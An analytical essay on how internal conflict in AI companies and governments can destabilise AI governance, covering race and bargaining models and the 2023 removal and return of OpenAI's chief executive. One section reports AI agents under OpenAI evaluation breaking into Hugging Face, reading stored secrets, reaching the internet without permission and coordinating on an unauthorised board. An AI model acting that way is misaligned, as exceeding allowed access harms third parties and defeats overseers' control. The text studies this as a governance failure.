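# How conflict inside AI companies and governments could destabilise the governance of advanced AI

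## The actors, their divisions and what stable governance means

AI governance is the set of laws, contracts, company policies and working practices that determine who may build and use AI systems, and on what terms. For the most capable systems, a small number of organisations make most of these decisions. Some are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others are governments, above all those of the United States and China, which buy the systems, regulate them and control the trade in the chips they run on. Each of these organisations contains people who want different things and have some power to get them, though news reports tend to treat it as a single actor. Conflicts among these people can determine whether a rule about AI stays in force after the people who wrote it have left.

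### Who holds power in a company and in a government

A company's board of directors holds formal power over it and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Founders often have more power than a board seat gives them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns a modest part of Meta, but his shares carry extra votes that give him a majority of the total. Investors have influence because most developers cannot pay for chips and data centres on their own. The number of investors can also grow quickly. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Researchers have influence because few people know how to train a frontier model and rival companies bid for those who do. If enough of them threaten to leave together, they can affect a company's decisions as much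 as a board vote can.

The US government divides its work on AI among bodies with different jobs. The Pentagon buys models for military use. Intelligence agencies also use models and try to find out what foreign ones can do. The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips while helping American firms sell abroad, and these two aims can conflict. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission police unfair competition and deception of consumers. The fifty states pass their own AI laws, and their attorneys general bring their own cases, unless federal law or action overrides state law (pre-emption). Other governments have similar divisions, though outsiders see much less of them in China.

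A faction is a group within one organisation or government that pursues its own policy and has some power to advance or block decisions. The power to block distinguishes a faction from a school of opinion. Internal conflict is a struggle between factions of the same company or government over who decides and what they decide. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay that predates the events of 2026, uses the word "faction" more loosely. It divides the public debate into "doomsayers" who fear extinction, "reformers" who care about present harms such as biased policing software, and "warriors" who focus on national security and China. Those camps run across companies and ministries, and most of their members cannot block anything. The essay's point about motives still applies to factions in the narrower sense. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Zuckerberg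 both argued for regulation on grounds of public safety, and the rules they favoured would have been expensive enough to keep smaller competitors out. A dispute argued in terms of safety may also be about money, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each matters.

Treating a company as one actor can hide the cause of a harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, 2019) discusses the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

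### Stable governance and four ways of losing it

Governance is stable when its rules and decision rights remain binding after leaders change, a rival gains ground or an incident occurs. A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a question, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive or a legislature's right to set a budget. Stable governance can still be bad, since a bad rule can last for decades, and its rules can change. Governance becomes unstable when people who have relied on a rule, perhaps to their own disadvantage, find that they can no longer rely on it. This can take four forms.

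Reversal means undoing a decision. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each side stayed open to retaliation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count it among the cases in which rivals held off the dangers of a new technology, "at least for a while". The treaty lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002. He used the treaty's exit clause, so a reversal can be lawful.

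Paralysis means that nobody can make a decision. From December 2018 to January 2019, parts of the US government closed for 35 days because President Trump and Congress could not agree on money for a border wall. Neither could settle the budget without the other's agreement.

In an override, someone bypasses the body entitled to decide. Congress barred military aid to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, in the mid-1980s. While the ban remained law, staff of the National Security Council, a White House office, kept financing the rebels, partly with the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran.

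Escalation means moving from dispute to coercion or force. In September 1993 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, issued a decree dissolving parliament, which he had no constitutional power to do. The deputies voted to remove him, and two weeks after the decree, tanks fired on the parliament building.

These four headings are a working division for comparing cases, not a theory. They also overlap, and one case can fall under several. In Yeltsin's case, paralysis came first, then an override by decree, and then escalation.

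### Conflict as a danger and as a check

There are two opposed views of how internal conflict affects rules. One is that it wrecks them, because the losers of an argument wait for a new leader or a crisis and then undo the result, and outsiders learn to discount the organisation's promises. (Theories of bargaining give more exact conditions for when deals between rivals break down.) The other is that the greater danger is a single group in undisputed control of a powerful technology, and that rivals are best placed to notice an abuse and stop it. Some writers extend this argument to whole AI projects and would prefer several projects to one.

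James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, agreed with much of both views. *The Federalist 10*, which he published in 1787, begins by blaming faction for instability, injustice and confusion, the "mortal diseases" of popular government. His definition of faction is harsher than the neutral one above. He means a group of citizens with a shared passion or interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the community.

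Madison considers two cures for faction, removing its causes and controlling its effects. He rejects the first because it would require either abolishing liberty, which he thinks worse than faction itself, or giving every citizen the same opinions and interests, which is impossible while human reason is fallible and people own different amounts and kinds of property. A minority faction can "clog the administration" and convulse society, but the majority can outvote it. A majority faction is more serious because it can use its votes to oppress others. To control it, Madison proposes a large republic with elected representatives. The more parties and interests a country contains, the less likely it is that a majority will share a motive for oppression, and the harder it will be for such a majority to act together.

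*The Federalist 51* (1788), probably also by Madison, applies the same reasoning within government. Each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. Officials need both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison thought rival interests could make up for a lack of virtue in private affairs as well as public ones, so it is reasonable to try applying the argument to companies.

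Madison's argument applies only in part to AI companies. A board can resist a chief executive as Madison intended if its members do not owe their seats to that executive. A safety team whose budget is set by executives is in a weaker position, even if everyone is sincere. A handful of frontier developers also looks more like the small society Madison distrusted, where there are few parties and one can easily become dominant, than like his large republic. On this account, rivalry alone does little to check power. Effective checks also require independence, legal means of resistance and a large number of interests, and each of these may be missing.

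Madison also writes that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models and measures them against thresholds it set itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined one part of the August 2026 report with access to confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR's ability to disagree in public has some value, but it had no authority to settle the matter.

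### Structural risk

The idea of structural risk, which Dafoe, a political scientist, and Zwetsloot set out in their 2019 essay, starts from the situation people are in, whereas both views of conflict start from what people want. People who study the harms of AI usually divide them into misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad end, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In both cases, the agent at the end of the causal chain could have prevented the harm by acting better. Structural risk arises from incentives and competition, so replacing or reforming any one agent would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

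Their main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. European railway timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

AI and the situation around it can change each other. If AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so strike first in a crisis, even if no AI weapon was involved. The situation can also change the AI, as with the disabled brake at Uber.

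The main worry of this kind among frontier developers is a race, in which each party gives up some safety for speed because it fears that another will arrive first. A race can end in coordination failure, an outcome worse for all the parties than one they could have reached together. Leads in this industry are short. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent ranking, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported it as the frontier changing hands "again". But competition does not always erode safety. Buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for it, and firms advertise it. The pressure to give up safety is greatest where the harm would fall on people who are not customers, or where second place is worth little.

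*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, points out that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents, and that defining them as the risks in which structural causes are especially important leaves the boundary vague. That seems right, since almost any accident can be traced partly to a deadline or a budget. We can still use the concept to ask whether another chief executive would have done the same thing under the same pressure. If so, one faction's victory over another will change less than both expect.

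Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for remedies in norms and institutions. These need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and the political means to punish a breach. Legislatures and courts can supply much of this within a country, but no authority stands above countries to do the same between them.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

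Frontier models have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an eleven-week investigation inside the company. Its central estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributes most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI, though human researchers remain in control of the work. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat carried, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that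 publishing them could show other developers how to go faster.

Even public models are becoming hard to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. But when the research institute Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the institute's standard for an employee. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that performance on real research tasks lags well behind popular forecasts, and that the gap is widening. It is therefore unclear how soon AI could do AI research alone.

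Current AI models can do damage. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Roughly 700 agents attacked over six days, according to a METR count reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete their evaluations.

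In the weeks before the attack, knowledge of the agents' behaviour was split between teams, so saying that "OpenAI knew" can mean very little. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board. They decided that the evaluation could go on. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the same board and had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. Information and the authority to stop the test were held by different groups. This was not a factional fight, since nothing in Axios' account suggests that the two groups were at odds.

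OpenAI (2026) then announced a review of what had gone wrong, involving outside advisers and overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the matter, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The Trump administration, meanwhile, was encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

### Four questions for each case

Disputes of this kind differ greatly in scale, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. The first is which people or offices disagreed, and what each stood to gain. The second is who was supposed to decide. A charter, contract or statute usually specifies this, and where it does not, the gap helps explain the dispute. The third is whether the decision held. The answer depends on when it is assessed, because a settlement that looks firm after a week can collapse within a year.

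The last question, and the easiest to skip, is what changed in the governance of AI. A dramatic quarrel may change no rules, so it can matter less than a routine procurement clause that changes what the military may do with a model. Disputes settled quietly seldom reach the press, so the known cases probably make internal conflict look more destructive than it usually is.

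## Three models of when rivalry breaks agreements

Rivals often fail to reach a deal that would leave all of them better off, or reach one and then break it. Three explanations from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, are relevant to AI companies and governments. A race model explains why developers may give up safety to finish first. Bargaining theory explains why a promise can be worthless when the party making it is about to become much stronger. The theory of two-level games explains why negotiators who agree with each other may still fail to win approval at home. Only this last theory already includes factions, so the other two need some adapting before they apply to struggles inside one organisation.

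### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of an AI race that later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then runs its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

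A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins and its AI works, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss a team feels when another wins. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even if its staff are on good terms with the winner's.

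Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by some amount, the lead, and picks a safety level s. If the other team (the laggard) lets it win, the laggard can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the laggard. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety level must be just below s − lead. It would then win, and could expect just under s − lead. Overtaking therefore pays only if

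s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s × e > lead.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake. It chooses

s = min(1, lead/e),

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the leader can maintain complete safety. If enmity rises to 0.5, its safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. At an enmity of 1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

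The extra risk leaves both sides worse off without changing who wins. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader wins the race with an expected payoff of 0.4, and the laggard can expect 0.2. If both had taken every precaution, the leader would still have won, and they would have received 1 and 0.5. But an agreement to do this would not hold by itself. Once the leader commits to complete safety, the laggard can lower its own safety level to just under 0.8, win, and expect nearly 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it would get under the agreement. At an enmity of 1, the laggard has no reason to want an agreement, because it gets nothing from a safe race that it loses. The leader would have to offer it a share of the benefits.

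In the model, internal politics matters mainly through its effect on enmity, e. If control of the laggard passes from a faction that could accept second place to one that could not, e might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The leader would then cut its precautions by more than half, although nothing had changed inside the leader itself. Decision-makers may also have more at stake than their organisation does. A chief executive whose job depends on being first may act on a higher e than the shareholders would choose.

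### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, and the race safer. They then vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

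| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The one exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others than against one.

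Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, a winner that cut corners must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill counts for little. Still, the finding complicates the case for having developers publish more about their AI models, since rivals can use published test scores to see how close they are.

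### Luck, waiting and frustrated laggards

The warning about openness depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead gives each team a chance of winning that rises with its advantage, at a rate set by a number m, called decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win and the leader's safety level becomes min(1, lead/e) again, so the 2013 result is a special case of this model.

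Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a team that cuts a corner can be surer of gaining from it. Public knowledge leads teams to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut their precautions steeply if they turn out to be close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Openness therefore helps while progress is uncertain but may do harm near the end of a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

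The atomic bomb shows how m can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, research had become more secret and American spending was rising steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity, so the two causes cannot be separated in this case.

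Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were behind and built quickly, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The example shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the race increased the number of weapons and nobody measured how carefully either side built them.

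*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over multiple periods. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn. A larger lead can make this race more dangerous, which never happens in the 2013 model. If enmity is high and the laggard's crude version has a fair chance of success, the laggard gambles on it, but would become more careful if it caught up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have a real chance, it holds back, and the race becomes riskier when it catches up.

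In the same model, safety research can increase the total risk. Making a dangerous version somewhat safer can lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have used a weaker one. This happens only for some improvements, and a large enough one reduces the risk. Enmity is the only factor whose effect has a consistent direction. In all of these race models, more enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged.

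Unlike the earlier models, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) allows competitors to make agreements. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as most countries have forgone nuclear weapons while receiving help with civilian nuclear power. Such an agreement can be self-enforcing, because each side would lose more by leaving than by staying. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

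### Promises that a stronger rival would break

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should be able to do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the result they expect from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to agree. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have a reason to bluff about them. Or both sides may see a good deal but be unable to make it binding because one of them will later want to break it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

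For example, two sides are dividing a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and if they fight today, the winner takes both prizes. One side is declining, and its chance of winning a fight will fall from 0.7 today to 0.3 tomorrow.

If the two sides fight today, the declining side can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 and the rising side 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5, for a total of 1.8. Peace would leave them 2 to share, so both would do better with a split of 1.4 and 0.6.

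But part of the 1.4 has to come tomorrow. Even if the declining side receives the whole of today's prize, it needs another 0.3 to match what it could get by fighting. If the rising side makes the offer tomorrow, it will offer only 0.2, because it knows that the declining side could then expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining side, less than the 1.3 it could get by fighting today, so it fights even though both sides understand the situation perfectly.

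If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, a fight tomorrow would be worth 0.4 to it, so the rising side has to offer that much. Peace can then be worth 1.4, which is more than 1.3, so the deal holds.

The first result depends on who makes tomorrow's offer. In Fearon's model of preventive war, one state makes every demand. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a test more favourable to peace. He asks how much the rising side could credibly leave the other side if it accepts nothing less than it could get by fighting. With a 0.7 chance of winning tomorrow, the rising side can secure 0.6 and could leave 0.4. Peace would again be worth up to 1.4, so there need be no fight. If the declining side's chance fell to 0.1, the rising side could secure 0.8 and leave only 0.2, so the declining side would do better by fighting, whoever made the offer. An institution that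 lets the weaker party propose terms can therefore save a deal after a moderate shift in power, but not after an extreme one.

Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the parties would save by not fighting. Over a long future, this threshold can be low. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake and both sides are patient, an expected shift of about 11 percentage points is enough. The declining side would lose its better terms for good, and the rising side has only a short time to compensate it.

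The condition also covers disputes over sources of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel took from Syria in 1967. Advanced chips are similar, since a country that obtains them can bargain harder later. Small concessions need not lead to a fight if each adds only a little to the other side's strength, but there is a danger of one when the next concession would add a lot.

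The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligent AI, mainly because of commitment problems. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from developing it. Whether the post's conclusion follows depends on how sudden the advantage would be. If the leading state expected to be invulnerable to its rivals within a year, they would have little reason to trust any promise it made today. The shift might be too small to prevent a deal if rivals kept catching up within months.

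### Commitment problems inside a country or company

Courts can enforce promises within a country, so commitment problems ought to be milder there than between states. They still arise because one Congress cannot bind the next, and a party that expects to lose power may protect its policies in ways that leave everyone worse off. Powell treats this as the same mechanism as preventive war. In both cases, a party accepts losses to use its power while it has it, because it does not trust what its successor will do.

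He also shows how factions can start a war that a unified country would avoid. Suppose a country has a 0.7 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. War is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the prize to the country, and its rival would concede up to 0.73 to prevent one. A unified country would take the deal. But suppose whoever holds office keeps 80% of what the country gets and leaves 20% to the opposition, and victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of staying in office from 50% to 80%. The faction can then expect about 0.43 from war and less than 0.37 from the best available peace deal. The opposition would gain by promising the faction a larger share after a change of power, but it cannot make that promise binding.

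Much the same could happen in a company. A chief executive who expects a compromise to end in dismissal may prefer an open fight that damages the company, if winning would make the job secure. Severance pay and a guaranteed board seat, which a court would enforce, can make the compromise credible.

### Agreements that fail at home

Negotiators can also fail without a race or a change in power. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader as playing two games at once, one against foreign counterparts and one against people at home who must accept the result. Their acceptance may be formal, such as a vote in the US Senate, or informal, such as a ministry's cooperation. A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements the home side would approve. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

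Suppose two countries are discussing a pause in training larger AI models. One can approve a pause of 0 to 4 months and the other a pause of 3 to 8, so they can agree on anything from 3 to 4 months. Then a faction in the first country gains the power to veto any pause longer than 2 months. The win-sets no longer overlap, so no deal is possible, even though neither negotiator has changed position and most people in both countries may still want one.

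The timing of the veto affects what kind of instability follows. If the faction is known before the talks begin, the talks stall. If it gains its veto after signature, a deal that looked settled collapses, and the other country may believe it has been cheated. Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader makes a sincere promise but cannot keep it. For example, President Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, but the Senate refused to approve it. A partner that mistakes involuntary defection for bad faith may punish the people who wanted the agreement to succeed.

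Internal division can also help a country negotiate, a point Putnam took from earlier bargaining theory. Suppose the first country wants as short a pause as possible, and its faction's limit is 3 months rather than 2. The negotiator can truthfully say that nothing longer will pass. The other country would rather have 3 months than no pause, so it accepts and gives up any chance of 4. The first country gets the best terms available, though a limit of 2 months would have prevented a deal.

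Every negotiator has a reason to claim to face such a faction. If the other side suspects a bluff and insists on 3.5 months, the talks can fail even though both would have accepted 3. Public votes and published statements make a faction's limit easier to believe than private warnings do. Such evidence is easier to find for the US Congress than for the Chinese leadership or a private company's board.

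Factions can create agreements as well as limit their terms. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Putnam's opening case, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and foreign pressure helped it win an argument it had been losing. Officials who favour AI safety rules could in principle use a foreign offer in the same way. So could a company's safety team if a rival offered to match a precaution the team wanted.

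### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

The race models treat each team as a single mind, and Fearon treats each state the same way. He says in a footnote that leaders who gain from a war while others suffer for it are very important in practice, but he leaves them out. In AI companies, this omission can lead to overestimating or underestimating how attractive it is to cut corners. Cutting corners is less attractive than the formula implies if researchers would resign over a dropped precaution, and more attractive if executives' pay depends on a release date. Treating a company as a single mind also assumes that it knows everything its parts know, which was not true of OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

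The assumption of a single winner matters even more. In the 2013 model, the race ends when one team finishes, and only that team can cause a disaster. But OpenAI had not won any race when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cases where the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and find that both sides then invest less in safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The simpler model may therefore be too optimistic.

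In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic. The lead among frontier developers has changed hands many times, and companies in second place still earn money, which suggests an enmity well below 1. Rivals who expect to meet again can also punish a broken agreement, but that protection fails if one side could gain a permanent advantage. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers, who cannot rely on future dealings to keep the peace because the first shot may kill one of them. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies can cooperate is about whether one company could gain such an advantage. People who expect AI to automate its own development, and the first company to achieve this to stay ahead permanently, are in effect assuming a single winner, while those who expect gradual progress are assuming a repeated game.

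Capabilities are only partly known, because benchmarks show roughly where public models stand but companies often haven't released their most advanced models. Revealing more can put the discloser at a disadvantage. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew far more about its own army than the Russians did, and Fearon argues that it could not have convinced them of its strength without weakening its plan of attack. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it redacted METR's evidence.

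None of the models includes inspection, which would help with some problems more than others. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard gains at most 0.3 by breaking an agreement on complete safety. A certain penalty of 0.3 would therefore deter it, as would a penalty of 0.6 if inspectors caught half of all breaches. Inspectors would have to catch the breach before the race ended, because a winner with a decisive advantage could ignore the penalty. Inspection helps much less with a commitment problem, because the stronger side can break its promise openly. Powell makes the related point that better information about Hitler's aims brought Britain closer to war in 1939. Inspection might enlarge a win-set by persuading a suspicious faction to approve a longer pause, or shrink it by leading another faction to reject any deal that let foreigners into its data centres.

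### What would count as evidence

The race explanation predicts that a developer's precautions will change with its rival's position. The developer will shorten its tests when a competitor draws close and lengthen them again when the gap widens. Or, if the 2022 model is right, a capable company that has fallen behind will take the largest risks. It would count against the explanation if a company kept its precautions while a bitter rival closed in, or dropped them when no rival was near. A cut in safety spending during a competitive year is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the company might have made the cut anyway.

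In a commitment problem, by contrast, the party that expects to lose power should start the fight, do so before the loss, and reject terms it would have accepted with a guarantee. If the rising party attacks first, or if the parties fight even though a reliable guarantor is available, the cause is probably something else. Powell warns that the term becomes meaningless if it is applied to every case where trust was lacking. It is useful only for cases with a large, rapid shift in power that the parties saw coming.

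The two-level account predicts that negotiators will reach a deal and that someone identifiable, with the power to block it, will then do so or reduce its scope. It also predicts that a side with a credible veto at home will get better terms. If a deal collapsed even though everyone whose consent mattered had approved it, the win-sets did not cause the collapse.

One event can fit more than one of these models, as when a faction vetoes a pause because it fears a rival's growing strength. Records from before the agreement broke down are the best evidence for telling the models apart. Once a deal has failed, each side has a reason to say it was afraid of the other, but minutes or messages from the preceding weeks may show that it was worried about something else.

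## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the legal right to do so, and no court or regulator objected. Within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power, so they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a share of the profits, up to a cap. The non-profit kept legal control of the subsidiary, and its directors chose their own successors. The directors' duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and they had no obligation to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this arrangement,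 according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

Three directors left during 2023 and the others did not replace them, so six remained in November. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

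This design was promising by Madison's standards, because the outside directors held no shares in the company and investors could not remove them. But the company they controlled depended largely on employees who could resign and computers that Microsoft owned.

### Five days in November

Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman, and told Microsoft only minutes before they told the public. In their statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as board chair. He resigned from the company the same day.

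Over the weekend investors and senior staff, including Murati, pressed for Altman's return. The directors negotiated with him, but on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter that more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

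The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November, California time, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. The old board won some concessions, as Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at once and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

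### Why legal control was not enough

The directors lawfully reversed their own decision to remove the chief executive after the employees and Microsoft threatened to go elsewhere, which they were entitled to do. Neither the employees nor Microsoft ever claimed a right to choose who held the post.

The threat was strong because staff and capital could leave together. Microsoft could have put pressure on OpenAI's finances by itself, but that would have damaged its own investment. Employees who left without Microsoft's support would have needed new jobs and a great many chips. Microsoft's offer to hire them would have provided both. Researchers could have continued their work on the same kind of machines, and Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's models. The directors would have kept control of the legal entity and its charter, but with hardly any staff.

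OpenAI was also arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. An employee's shares worth $1 million at that price would be worth very little if most of the staff left, whether or not that employee had signed the letter, but about $1 million again if the threat to leave worked. Signing therefore made sense even for someone who doubted Altman's honesty, and more so as more people signed. The letter shows how badly employees wanted the company to survive, but it is poor evidence of what they thought about the directors' complaint.

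Putnam's account of negotiators who need approval at home fits the directors' position quite well. In practice, their decision needed the consent of people who had no formal say in it, and the directors learned only afterwards that they lacked that consent.

### What the directors and Altman's side say happened

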